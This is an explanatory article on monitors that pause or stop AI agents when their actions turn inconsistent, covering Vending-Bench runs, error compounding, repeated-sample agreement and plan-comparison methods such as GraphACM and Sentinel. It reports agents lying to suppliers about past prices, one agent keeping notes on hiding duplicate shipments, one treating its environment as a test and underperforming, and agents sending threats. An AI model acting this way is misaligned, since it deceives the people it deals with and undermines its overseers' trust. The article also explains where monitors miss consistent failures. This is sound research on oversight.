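# Incoherence breakers: halting an AI agent's inconsistent actions before they compound

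## What an incoherence breaker is, and how an agent's errors compound

An incoherence breaker monitors an AI agent, measures how far the agent's actions contradict one another, and pauses, corrects or ends the work when the contradiction passes a set level. An agent here is an AI model that repeatedly chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. A run is one attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. The term "incoherence breaker" is descriptive, and most of the research appears under other names, chiefly runtime monitoring, failure detection, selective prediction and agent uncertainty.

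The argument for an incoherence breaker is that a small early mistake can spoil everything after it, and that signs of trouble appear while there is still time to act. Researchers disagree about where to look for these signs. Some sample several possible actions from the agent at the same step and check whether they agree. Others compare each action with the agent's earlier plan. Still others ignore consistency and assess what harm the action would do. Another option is to let several runs finish without interruption and choose among the results.

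### A run that failed over a delivery

In *Vending-Bench*, Backlund and Petersson (2025) had AI agents run a simple simulated vending machine business. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day to operate the machine, orders stock from wholesalers by email, and sends a second program (a sub-agent) to fill the machine. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI models run businesses.

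The shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, lasted about 18 simulated days. The agent treated its orders as delivered before they had arrived, so the sub-agent found nothing to put in the machine and reported errors. The agent also thought ten days without a sale meant failure, when the actual condition was ten consecutive days without paying the fee. It searched for a support team and wrote to an executive team, neither of which existed, and by message 245 it had announced that the business was closing. When the $2 fee kept coming out of the account, the agent reported it to the FBI at message 359 as a cyber financial crime. By its count, $24 had been "stolen" and $476 of the original $500 remained. It then refused automatic reminders to continue, and its last message, number 1,076, was blank.

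Backlund and Petersson point out that a person could have recovered by waiting for the email that confirms delivery or by checking the inventory later in the day. They found the same mistake behind most of the failures they read, in both strong and weak models. The agent saw an expected arrival date, assumed on the morning of that date that the goods were there, and strayed from its task when they were not. Models strayed in very different ways. OpenAI's o3-mini began typing its commands as ordinary text and failed to issue a working one for about 1,300 messages. Claude 3.5 Haiku sent a supplier legal threats with deadlines that shrank from 30 days to one second.

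Some derailed runs recovered. In one, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash declared the business dead at message 245 and produced hundreds of useless replies. Around message 1,081, it noticed the date on an old delivery email, restocked the machine and made some sales. A breaker that ended every run at the first sign of collapse would have stopped this one before it recovered.

A full memory does not explain the collapses. The agents could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of their history (a token is a short piece of text), and Claude 3.5 Sonnet stopped selling an average of 51 days after that window filled. Across models, the correlation between the day the window filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167.

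Later models do far better. On the leaderboard of Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a successor test with dishonest suppliers and late deliveries, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,514.70 after a simulated year, also starting with $500. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages, and the best models keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout. The new version also provides better note-taking and reminder tools, so the improvement is not due to the models alone. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy could earn about $63,000, according to *Vending-Bench 2*, Epoch AI's page tracking the results.

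The faults that remain in the higher-ranked models look different from the FBI episode. *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (Andon Labs, 2026) reports that all three models deceived their suppliers. Claude Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had paid by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that its previous distributor had charged the lower figures. According to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 assumed that bankrupt suppliers and complaining customers were parts of a test, placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices, and came twelfth. A device built to catch meltdowns might well miss both kinds of fault, since neither is a meltdown.

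### Why the same input gives different actions

The Vending-Bench agent runs in a very simple loop. On each pass, the model receives its instructions and the recent history, then writes text that usually contains a command, such as to send an email or check a balance. A program carries out the command and adds the result to the history.

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software around it normally draws one at random according to those probabilities. An output drawn this way is called a sample. Two samples from the same input can differ by a word, and sometimes that difference changes the agent's action. The two runs then get different results back and have different histories from that point on.

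In five runs from the same starting position, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged a net worth of $2,217.93, but its worst run ended at $476 without selling anything. In its best run, it tracked average daily sales and worked out that weekends were busier. Some of that spread comes from the simulation, because another AI model wrote the suppliers' replies and customer demand included random noise. A cleaner way to measure the agent's own variability is to freeze a run at one point and sample the next action several times.

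### Bias and variance

Suppose two agents each answer a set of ten questions ten times, and each gets 10 of its 100 answers wrong, for an accuracy of 90%. The first agent gives the same wrong answer to question seven all ten times and makes no other errors. The second gets each question wrong once.

Repeating a question helps only with the second agent. Its answers to every question split nine to one, so the disagreement is visible and a majority vote is right every time. The first agent gives the same answer each time, so on question seven every vote goes to the wrong answer.

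Statisticians call the part of an error that stays the same from sample to sample *bias*, and the part that changes *variance*. For squared errors the two add up exactly:

error = bias² + variance

A right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 1. The first agent has a bias of 1 on question seven and 0 on the other nine, so its average squared bias is 0.1 and its variance is 0. The second agent has an average score of 0.1 on every question, which gives a squared bias of 0.01 and a variance of 0.09. Both agents have a total error of 0.1. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "error incoherence" for the share of total error that is variance, which is 0 for the first agent and 0.9 for the second.

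An agent that is wrong in the same way on nearly every sample is *consistent-wrong*, and measuring disagreement between its samples can't detect the error. The vending-machine failures seem to mix consistent and inconsistent errors. Many models misjudged the delivery, which suggests something close to bias, but what each agent did next varied widely.

### How errors compound

If an agent gets each step right with probability *p*, and a single error ruins the task, its chance of completing *t* steps is *p*^*t*. Over 100 steps, that chance is about 37% if the agent is 99% reliable per step, and about 90% if it is 99.9% reliable.

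The same formula, turned round, gives the length of task an agent can finish with a chosen success rate *s*. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, write it as

H = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9%, it has the same chance on a 693-step task. Removing nine errors in ten makes the feasible task ten times as long, so a gain that looks trivial on a short test can matter a great deal on a long one. If every message in a 3,000-message Vending-Bench 2 run had to be right, an agent would need about 99.98% reliability per message to finish half the time.

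This arithmetic assumes, as Sinha and colleagues state, that every step has the same independent chance of success and that the agent never repairs a mistake. The second assumption is false for the Gemini run that recovered. Their experiments are mostly about the first.

One experiment used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a dictionary that assigns five-letter words whole numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names one word, and the model looks up its number, adds it to a running total and reports the total. All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first step. Yet by turn 15, the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. A model with a constant 99% accuracy per step would still have an 86% chance.

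Measured accuracy per turn did fall as the task went on. Carrying forward a wrong total cannot explain this, because Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. The remaining possible explanations were that the growing length of the text degraded the model's work or that the model was reacting to the mistakes in the text.

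To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past answers with artificial ones containing a chosen proportion of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free history, smaller models still did worse than at the start, which is the effect of length, while models above 200 billion parameters were almost perfect. As the proportion of planted errors rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They attribute it to training, which teaches a model to continue a text in the most likely way, and the most likely continuation of a text full of mistakes contains more mistakes.

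They tried several remedies:

- Telling the model to recheck its total at every turn gave mixed results. The checking used up the available context, and the models sometimes made new arithmetic errors while doing it.
- Showing the model only its most recent turns helped considerably, though this suits a task where the latest total is all one needs to know.
- Letting the model reason in writing before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 family. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

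The last result limits how widely the finding applies, because leading models now commonly reason before they act. But it comes from one family of models on one artificial task, adding up numbers, which is very different from running a business. Sinha and colleagues also read other researchers' annotated failures on three more realistic agent tests. They judged that roughly 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions that call for tools), 33% on WebShop (simulated online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household chores in a text world) resembled self-conditioning. They made these judgements by hand, and an agent may repeat a failing action for other reasons, so the percentages show little more than that the pattern is common.

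If an agent's errors make further errors more likely, catching the first one prevents more errors than we would predict by treating them as independent. It also matters whether the old mistakes stay in the agent's context when it resumes, because they could lead to new ones.

### The four parts of a breaker

The name comes from software engineering, which took it from the electrical device. *Circuit Breaker* (2014), an article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, credits Michael Nygard's book *Release It* with popularising the pattern. The problem is a program that depends on a remote service. When the service stops responding, callers pile up waiting for it, run out of resources and fail in their turn. A breaker sits between the two and has four parts:

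- **Signal:** what the breaker measures. Here it is the number of calls that time out.
- **Threshold:** the level at which it trips. In the article's example, five timeouts without a success in between.
- **Response:** what it does on tripping. It returns an error at once, without making the call.
- **Reset:** how normal service resumes, either by an operator's hand or by a trial call.

The breaker has three states, whose names follow electrical usage and so sound backwards at first. In the normal state, *closed*, calls go through while the breaker counts failures. When failures reach a threshold, the breaker becomes *open* and blocks every call. After a set interval it becomes *half-open* and lets one call through as a trial. If that call succeeds, the breaker closes again; if it fails, the wait starts over. Designs differ in how they count failures. Microsoft's *Circuit Breaker Pattern*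 counts them within a fixed period, and the 2014 article suggests separate thresholds for different faults, such as ten for timeouts and three for failed connections. The 2014 article also warns that some errors are part of normal operation and should not trip the breaker.

Stock exchanges call their trading halts "circuit breakers." The name also refers to a separate 2024 training method that changes a model's internal workings to prevent harmful outputs.

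All four parts carry over to an agent, but two of them become much harder to build. A timeout is an unmistakable sign of failure. When the vending agent wrote to the FBI, nothing timed out, because the email tool worked as instructed. An agent breaker has to infer failure from the content of actions that executed successfully.

The reset is harder too. A trial call to a remote service uses few resources, and the service may have recovered by itself in the meantime, but an agent's history does not correct itself. The simulation kept prompting the vending agent to continue its mission, which amounts to a trial call. Each prompt was added to the same history of closure notices and crime reports, and the run never resumed. The Gemini agent received the same prompt and did resume, but only after more than 800 messages.

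### What an action can be compared with

An action can be incoherent because it conflicts with any of three things. One example is the vending agent's message announcing that it was closing the business.

A breaker could compare the announcement with *other samples from the same state*. It would freeze the run just before message 245, sample the model's next action ten times, and count how many of the ten also closed the business. If only one did, the announcement was a chance slip, and tripping the breaker is justified. If all ten did, the breaker would let the announcement through. Such agreement is quite possible after fifty messages about imminent collapse, since every sample starts from the same history.

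A breaker could instead compare the agent's actions with *the run's own earlier plan*. If an agent planned to buy, stock and sell goods but is now closing the company, it has departed from its plan, regardless of the other samples. The weakness of this method is that good agents also change their plans. An agent whose supplier has gone out of business should drop the orders it meant to place. A breaker that trips on this change makes a *false stop*, which is a trip on legitimate work that would have succeeded.

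The third comparison is with *the user's instruction*. Closing a business clearly contradicts an instruction to run it. But instructions are short and leave most things open, so many bad actions do not contradict them. Under the instructions in Vending-Bench 2, only the final bank balance counts. Andon Labs found that Grok 4.7, from Elon Musk's AI company, had written in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments. Hiding the next one would be consistent with the agent's plan and its literal instruction, and the agent might well choose the same action in repeated samples. If a breaker lets such an action through, that is a *missed failure*, and none of the three comparisons is sure to prevent it.

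## Stopping when repeated samples disagree

Sampling an agent's next action twice from the same state can expose a contradiction before the agent does any damage. If the two samples contradict each other, at least one is probably wrong, which the first sample alone would not have shown. This suggests that the agent should not act yet in that case.

Checking whether repeated samples agree doesn't require knowing the right action, training a detector or seeing the model's internal probabilities, so a company can use this check on a model it rents over the internet. The check is also based on what the agent does, which may be more reliable than its stated confidence. Waiting usually does less harm than a wrong payment or a deleted file.

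The idea of comparing repeated samples predates agents. In self-consistency, which Wang and colleagues published in 2023, a model reasons through the same problem several times and the method selects the most common final answer. Semantic entropy, which Kuhn, Farquhar and colleagues developed in 2023 and 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning and treats a wide spread across the groups as a sign that the model may be making things up. Both methods were designed for single answers, whereas an agent reaches its answer through a series of actions.

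### The agreement score

Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, extends the approach to whole runs. The operator runs the agent *k* times on the same task and counts how often each final answer appears. The agreement score is the share of runs that give the most common answer:

*s* = (number of runs giving the most common answer) / *k*

The system acts only if *s* reaches a chosen threshold, and otherwise abstains. Its *coverage* is the share of tasks on which it acts.

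Suppose three runs give the release year of a film as 1994, 1994 and 1996, so the score is 2/3. With a threshold of 2/3 the system answers 1994, and with a threshold of 1 it withholds the answer. Three runs can only score 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so in practice the operator chooses between requiring a majority and requiring unanimity.

Requiring repeated runs to agree favours whichever answer the agent already gives most often, so its value depends on how the agent errs. If an agent gives the right year 80% of the time and the same wrong year otherwise, three independent runs all give the right year with probability 0.8³, or 51.2%, and all give the wrong year with probability 0.2³, or 0.8%. The system abstains on nearly half its attempts, but more than 98% of the answers it passes are right. If the agent instead gives the wrong year 80% of the time, the same rule passes the wrong year 51.2% of the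 time and the right year only 0.8% of the time.

Three runs are also a very small sample. Mehta uses Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an observed share can stray from the true one, to calculate the margin of error. With 95% confidence, it is

√(ln 40 / 2*k*)

which comes to 0.78 for three runs, 0.43 for ten and 0.30 for twenty. Three unanimous runs therefore guarantee only that the agent gives that answer at least 22% of the time. Any case for using so few runs has to come from experiments.

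### Eight thousand runs on 200 questions

Mehta tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on 200 questions from HotpotQA. Each answer combines facts from two paragraphs hidden among eight irrelevant ones. The agent had tools to search for titles, retrieve a text and submit an answer. Mehta ran each model ten times on each question, for 8,000 runs in all.

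Over ten runs on the same question, models averaged between 2.3 (Claude) and 4.2 (Llama) different sequences of actions. Depending on the model, accuracy was 82–87% on questions with one or two distinct sequences and 41–65% on questions with four or more. The gap was widest for Gemini, at 45 percentage points, and narrowest for Llama, at 18.

Mehta used AUROC to measure how well inconsistency distinguishes failures from successes. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen failure a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.0. The best consistency measure for each model scored between 0.62 (Claude) and 0.78 (Gemini). These measures are useful, but they give many failures lower risk scores than successes.

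Mehta then compared always answering by majority vote across three runs with answering only when all three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Majority vote of three | Accuracy when all three agree | Coverage when all three must agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
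| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting gained 0 to 2 points, compared with the 5 to 17 points that self-consistency had gained on single-answer problems. Mehta's explanation is that one wrong action early in a run, such as searching for the wrong person, commits the agent to a wrong path, and several runs may make the same mistake. Abstaining worked much better for three of the models, raising accuracy by 6 to 14 points on the questions they answered, but it left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. It follows from these figures that a single run would have correctly answered about 71% of the unanswered questions for Claude, 69% for GPT-5 and 58% for Llama.

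Neither method helps when an agent is consistent-wrong. Mehta sorted the questions by whether the agent's actions were consistent and whether its most common answer was right:

| Actions and answer | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent, right | 67.5% | 61.5% | 52.0% | 25.0% |
| Consistent, wrong | 10.0% | 9.0% | 9.0% | 5.5% |
| Inconsistent, right | 10.5% | 7.5% | 14.0% | 38.0% |
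| Inconsistent, wrong | 5.5% | 7.0% | 19.0% | 14.0% |

The columns don't add up to 100% because they omit questions with exactly three distinct sequences. Claude, the most accurate of the four models, made 61% of its errors consistently, compared with 25% for Llama. Checking for disagreement would therefore miss most of Claude's errors. Four models are too few to establish a trend, but the comparison suggests that the method may work less well on stronger agents.

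Gemini's failure to gain from unanimity is harder to explain. Mehta attributes it to a high rate of consistent-wrong questions, but Gemini's rate, 9.0%, is the same as GPT-5's and lower than Claude's. The likelier reason is that the table classifies questions by the agent's actions, while the unanimity rule compares only final answers. When Gemini's three answers agreed, they were wrong 26.6% of the time. That is about 17% of all questions, compared with about 7% for each of the other models. Gemini apparently often reached the same wrong answer by different routes. The number of distinct action sequences was the best detector of Gemini's failures, so a rule based on actions, which Mehta does not report, might have worked better than one based on answers.

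An operator can't fix an agent's errors by making it less random. On a subset of 20 questions, Mehta lowered the temperature, which controls how random each sample is, from 0.7 to 0. Claude and Gemini then repeated the same actions in every run, but accuracy stayed at 85% for Claude and 75% for Gemini.

### How much of the signal is difficulty?

The accuracy gap might only reflect difficulty, since hard questions can make an agent both inconsistent and wrong. Mehta checked this by sorting the questions into 132 easy, 32 medium and 36 hard ones, based on the four models' average accuracy. On easy questions, consistent behaviour still went with higher accuracy for Gemini (by 16.5 points), Llama (11.2) and GPT-5 (6.8), but not for Claude (−0.5). On medium questions, consistent behaviour went with higher accuracy for all four models, though some of the groups compared had as few as six questions.

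On the hard questions, the gap reversed for three models. Models tackled a hard question consistently in 61 cases, and Mehta's scoring marked 52 of them as wrong. About 30% of those 52 were correct answers in a different form, such as "Kelly Osbourne" for "Kelly Lee Osbourne", and a more lenient scoring method removed the reversal. The single annotator who checked the rest of the 52 judged them to be confident mistakes.

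After a statistical correction for difficulty, inconsistency was clearly linked to error for Gemini (a correlation of −0.49 between the number of sequences and accuracy), weakly linked for GPT-5 and Llama (−0.16 each) and not linked for Claude (0.01). Mehta suggests that Claude was right and consistent so often that there was little variation to measure.

If disagreement mostly measures how hard a task is, that matters less to an operator than to a scientist. An operator who doesn't know in advance which tasks are hard will welcome a signal that finds them, whatever its cause. But in that case, a measure of difficulty that takes less compute than repeated sampling might work as well.

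### Agreement early in a run

A breaker is supposed to act before the damage, but Mehta's results are much weaker early in a run. The AUROC of 0.62–0.78 comes from comparing completed runs. When Mehta used only the agreement among actions at step 2, the AUROC fell to 0.60 for Claude and 0.58 for Gemini, and was no better than chance for GPT-5 (0.50) and Llama (0.49).

The runs averaged only four to five steps, so step 2 was not especially early. Llama's runs had diverged by then on half the questions, and its accuracy was 71.7% on those and 85.8% on the ones where they diverged later. But ranking the questions by how much the runs agreed at that step did not separate failures from successes. Runs can reach the same document through different searches, or make different mistakes after the same search.

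Bouchard and Chauhan (2026), in *Beyond Single-Turn Confidence*, found much the same on other tasks. They tested five models on four sets of tool-using tasks, three of which involved serving a simulated customer of a shop, an airline or a telecoms company. Comparing completed runs was often the best way to predict failure, reaching an AUROC of 0.868 in one setting. In the customer-service tasks, comparing only the first actions typically predicted failure at close to chance, because the first action is usually a message to the customer whether or not the run later fails.

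They also ran the test closest to a working breaker. They froze the transcript of an airline task and resampled only GPT-4o mini's next action. The best AUROC was 0.588. This result covers one older model in one setting, but it agrees with Mehta's step-2 figures.

Late detection is acceptable for a question-answering agent because its searches change nothing and the only action that matters is giving the answer. An agent that sends emails or moves money can do harm at any step, and the harm may already have happened by the time several complete runs can be compared.

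### A planner that checks before every action

One system does use disagreement before each action, and it compares more than the actions themselves. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, built a planner for recovering computer networks after cyberattacks. It recommends a series of actions, such as disconnecting an infected server or restoring a backup, to a human operator. Each recommendation goes through the following steps:

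1. The model reads a description of the network, the security alerts and the actions taken so far, and proposes three candidate actions.
2. For each candidate, the same model predicts how long the recovery would still take afterwards. Hammar and colleagues measure recovery time in actions.
3. The system calculates how far the three predictions differ.
4. If they differ too much, the system abstains. Otherwise it picks the candidate with the shortest predicted recovery.
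5. After abstaining, the system obtains outside feedback on the action it would have chosen, either from a human expert or by trying the action on a digital replica of the network. It adds the feedback to the model's context and returns to the first step.

The measure of consistency in step 3 is

λ = exp(−β × variance of the predictions)

where β, set to 0.9, determines how sharply disagreement lowers the score. Identical predictions give 1, and widely different ones give nearly 0. The system abstains unless λ is above 0.9, a threshold that Hammar and colleagues chose using 100 examples of bad recommendations.

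In one of Hammar and colleagues' worked examples, the model considers isolating a database server, blocking an attacker's address or updating the firewall, and predicts 10, 12 and 11 further actions respectively. The variance is 2/3, so λ is about 0.55. This is well below 0.9, so the system would abstain, even though they present the example as a case of broad agreement. Even predictions of 10, 10 and 11 give only 0.82. If the predictions are whole numbers, all three must be identical for λ to reach 0.9.

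Comparing actions can wrongly flag a disagreement when two different actions are equally good. Comparing predicted outcomes lets the system accept both actions if their predicted results match. But the same model proposes the actions and predicts their outcomes. If it misunderstands the attack, it may propose three useless actions and predict the same quick recovery from each, and the check will pass them.

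In tests on 25 recorded incidents, the planner, which used a specially trained 14-billion-parameter model, needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover a network. The best of three much larger general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, needed 16.21. Abstaining does not account for most of that advantage. When Hammar and colleagues removed both the predictions and the feedback, the average rose from 12 actions to 21. Removing abstention raised the rate of hallucinated actions, meaning actions that bring recovery no closer, from 2% to 6%.

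The system asked for feedback 2.24 times on average, and about half of those requests (1.13) were unnecessary. In this design, each unnecessary request, or false stop, adds one trial on a replica or one question to an expert, which is tolerable during planning. False stops would burden an agent more if it had no replica.

### Comparing actions taken in the same situation

Once two runs have diverged, comparing them step by step can mislead. If one agent looks around the room before walking to the counter and another walks there directly, the first will be one step behind for the rest of the task. Their fifth actions will differ even if both agents would do the same thing in the same situation.

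*GraphACM* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) solves this by comparing actions the agent took in the same situation. The method runs the agent ten times and records the state before each action. A state includes the condition of the environment and what the agent has learned or done so far. When several runs reach the same state, the method merges those points into one node of a graph, and each action becomes an arrow to the next node.

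At every shared node, the method takes all pairs of runs that passed through it and calculates the share of pairs that chose the same action. A node that only one run visited scores 0. The score for the whole task adds up the node scores, each multiplied by the number of runs that visited the node, and divides the sum by the total number of actions in all the runs:

task score = Σ (visiting runs × node score) / total actions

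One example comes from ALFWorld, the simulated household, where the task was to put a saltshaker on a cabinet. At the start, five runs looked around and five went straight to the first countertop. Of the 45 pairs among these ten runs, 20 agreed, giving a node score of 0.44. Agreement was 0.60 after looking around and 0.80 at the first countertop. All ten runs then reached the second countertop and took identical actions from there.

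All ten runs also succeeded. Five took one opening action and five took the other, so the plain agreement score at the first step was 0.5. A breaker that required a clear majority before the agent could act would have stopped the task immediately, even though the choice of opening action didn't affect the outcome. The graph shows that the runs soon converged, which would not have been visible if they had been stopped.

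Ma and colleagues tested the method with three models on ALFWorld, on WebShop's simulated shopping tasks and on AppWorld, where an agent operates everyday apps by writing code. They counted a task as a success if at least half of its ten runs succeeded. These are the average AUROCs over all nine combinations of model and test:

| Method | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| GraphACM | 0.811 |
| Asking the model how confident it is | 0.769 |
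| Comparing tool calls step by step, including their details | 0.729 |
| Counting distinct action sequences, as Mehta did | 0.632 |

Counting distinct sequences did particularly badly on AppWorld, with scores between 0.476 and 0.531. A sequence counts as different if it contains even one extra action, which nearly always happens in long runs. Mehta's measure worked on runs of four or five steps but evidently does not work on runs of twenty.

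GraphACM scored 0.907–0.962 on ALFWorld and 0.754–0.883 on AppWorld, but only 0.636–0.718 on WebShop. Most WebShop runs follow the same routine of searching, clicking on a product, choosing options and buying, so an agent can easily buy the wrong thing in the same way every time. Some tasks on which every run failed had high consistency scores. Bouchard and Chauhan saw an extreme case of this with GPT-4o mini, which succeeded on only 11% of the telecoms tasks. When they had another model judge whether pairs of runs reached the same outcome, the AUROC fell to 0.342, well below chance. Most of the pairs were two failed runs, which could still be judged to have the same outcome.

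Part of GraphACM's success on ALFWorld may come from the length of the runs. Failed tasks there took 46–48 steps on average, and successful ones took 15–23. The formula divides by the number of actions and gives no credit for places that only one run visited, so long, wandering runs tend to score low. Ma and colleagues show that their score needs this division to work, but they don't compare it with a detector that only counts steps, which would need just one run.

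The method also requires someone to define, for each environment, when two situations are the same. In AppWorld, two states match if the agent has made the same successful changes and read the same information. A definition for an agent with an email account and a web browser would be much harder to write. Results also depend on how closely two actions must match. Ignoring the details of an action, such as which cupboard the agent walks to, lowered the average AUROC to 0.794 but slightly improved the results on AppWorld. Ma and colleagues warn against relying on consistency alone to authorise actions with serious consequences.

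### Tools that change and the cost of sampling

Repeated runs are only comparable if they all start from the same conditions. Mehta's agents searched a fixed collection of texts, so no run could affect the next. But if a booking agent takes the last seat on a flight in its first run, it finds the flight full in the second and acts differently. The disagreement then reflects the change in the booking system, not the agent's uncertainty. Another problem is that three complete runs may make three bookings.

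Test environments avoid this by giving every run its own copy of the system. Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents*, point out that an agent working on a person's own computer has no spare copies. They instead sample several possible actions at each step and execute only the one that a second model chooses.

This keeps the tools in order, and it improved results on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. A 375-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 73.3% to 77.9% with four candidates per step, and a smaller model's rose from 47.5% to 52.8%. However, the method always picks an action, so it never stops the agent. The models that chose among the candidates were also stronger than the agents they supervised, so the gains do not show that disagreement among the candidates was informative.

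Sampling single actions also takes many more tokens. With four to eight candidates per step, Bhandari and colleagues' method used 3.6 to 8.7 times as many tokens as an ordinary run, even though the agents finished in 40–50% fewer steps. Three full runs cost about three times as much as one. Mehta puts the price of three runs on a HotpotQA question at $0.03 to $0.15, which is trivial for an important question, but those runs were only a few steps long. Tripling the cost of a job that takes thousands of steps would add far more.

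The extra runs would be easier to justify if no method that needs less computation worked as well, but the studies conflict on this. Mehta asked three of the models to rate their own confidence from 0 to 100 and got AUROCs of 0.48–0.55, compared with 0.65–0.74 for consistency. Bouchard and Chauhan showed the model a transcript of its run and asked whether it had succeeded. Using the best version of each method in each setting, they got an average of 0.691 for self-assessment and 0.705 for comparing actions across runs. Self-assessment needed one extra call to the model, while the comparison needed three extra runs. In the GraphACM tests, asking the model did better on average than every consistency measure except GraphACM itself.

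An operator could save money by resampling only before actions that are hard or impossible to undo. This requires a separate way to recognise those actions, because disagreement between samples does not show how hard an action is to undo.

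## Stopping when a run departs from its own earlier plan

A breaker can also look for contradictions within a single run by comparing the agent's current plan with its plan from a moment earlier. A booking agent then makes only one booking, rather than the three it would make if the breaker had to compare three separate runs. The breaker can make this comparison after each step, when stopping the agent can still prevent harm. This requires a plan that a program can read at every step.

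Many of the models that control robots plan a short series of movements, let the robot carry out the first few and then plan again, so each plan overlaps with the one before and can be checked against it. In *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024) built a monitor called Sentinel that uses this overlap, and later researchers often compare their own detectors with it.

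### How Sentinel measures a change of plan

One of Sentinel's tests is a simulation in which two robot arms fold down the lids of a box. The model controlling the arms learned from human demonstrations. It produces movements by refining random noise, so the same scene can lead to different plans. Sentinel works as follows:

1. The model plans the next 16 movements, and the robot carries out the first four.
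2. The model receives the new state of the scene and plans another 16 movements. The last 12 movements of the old plan and the first 12 of the new one now cover the same period.
3. Sentinel measures the distance between the two versions of those 12 movements.
4. It adds the distance to a running total.
5. If the total exceeds a threshold, Sentinel stops the run. Otherwise the cycle repeats.

Because plans vary by chance, an old plan and a new one often differ for no important reason. Sentinel therefore samples a batch of plans each time and compares the batches. Each batch has 32 plans in the box task and 256 in tasks with more ways to succeed. The robot executes only one plan from each batch, so the method needs repeated samples but not repeated runs.

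One of the distances that Agia and colleagues use is the maximum mean discrepancy:

D = S(old, old) + S(new, new) − 2 × S(old, new)

Here S is the average similarity between plans drawn from the two batches in brackets. Similarity is 1 for identical plans and near 0 for very different ones.

Suppose a robot has to pass an obstacle. For simplicity, two plans count as identical if they pass it on the same side and completely different if they pass it on opposite sides.

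| Old plans | New plans | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| All left | All left | 0 |
| Half left, half right | All right | 0.5 |
| All left | All right | 2 |
| Half left, half right | Half left, half right | 0 |

A complete reversal gives the largest distance, and settling on a side gives a smaller one. The last row shows a weakness. If the model stays evenly split, the two batches match and the distance is 0, even though the plan the robot executes may switch sides from one cycle to the next.

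### Why Sentinel adds up the distances

After the model has replanned *j* times, the running total is

η = D₁ + D₂ + … + D*ⱼ*

Agia and colleagues use the total of the distances because it catches both a robot whose plans are slightly less consistent than usual throughout the run and one whose plans change sharply more often than usual. A simpler breaker would test each distance separately and trip on any large one.

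Suppose a successful run replans 50 times with an average distance of 0.1 and an occasional harmless jump to 0.4. A test of single distances needs a threshold above 0.4 to allow those jumps, so it would never catch a jittery robot whose distances are all 0.15. A test of the total distance would. Successful runs finish with a total of about 5, so the threshold could be 6, which the jittery robot exceeds at the 41st replanning.

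A drawback is that the total for a robot working normally but slowly, with distances of 0.1, will exceed 6 at the 61st replanning. The total rises with the length of the run as well as with inconsistency, so it partly acts as a time limit.

### The threshold and its guarantee

Agia and colleagues set the threshold using only successful runs, 50 for each simulated task and ten for a task with a real robot. The threshold is the 95th percentile of these runs' final totals. They don't need to collect examples of failure, which helps when failures could damage the robot.

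They also prove a limit on false stops. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the calibration runs, the chance that Sentinel's plan comparison stops it at any point is at most δ, which here is 5%. The proof has two steps:

- A distance is never negative, so the total never falls. A run that exceeds the threshold at any moment will still exceed it at the end, which means that it is enough to limit the final total.
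- The new run's final total is equally likely to take any rank among the *M* + 1 totals, where *M* is the number of calibration runs. Setting the threshold at the calibration total with rank (*M* + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, leaves a chance of at most δ that the new total is higher.

With 50 calibration runs and a δ of 5%, the rank is 49, so the threshold is the second-highest total. With ten runs, the rank is 11, but there are only ten totals. The strictest guarantee that ten runs can support is one false stop in eleven, or about 9%.

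The guarantee holds on average over many possible sets of calibration runs, so results with a particular set may be worse. Sentinel could meet it without catching any failures. It also doesn't cover successful runs under new conditions, when an operator most needs a monitor.

Experiments suggest that comparing a robot with its own plan can let it succeed in an unfamiliar setting. When Agia and colleagues changed the boxes to sizes outside the range in the demonstrations, the robot still succeeded in 41% of runs, and the plan comparison stopped only 7% of those. Three detectors that measured how unfamiliar the scene looked stopped all of the successful runs. *SAFECAST* (2026) studies whether deliberately altered scenes can make failure detectors more robust when conditions change.

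### Failures that follow a steady plan

In the box task, where most failures were erratic, the plan comparison caught 99% of failures and left 94% of successful runs alone. In another simulated task, two arms had to cover a box with a blanket. When the box was in an unfamiliar position, the robot often put the blanket in the wrong place without hesitating. The plan comparison caught only 12% of the failures.

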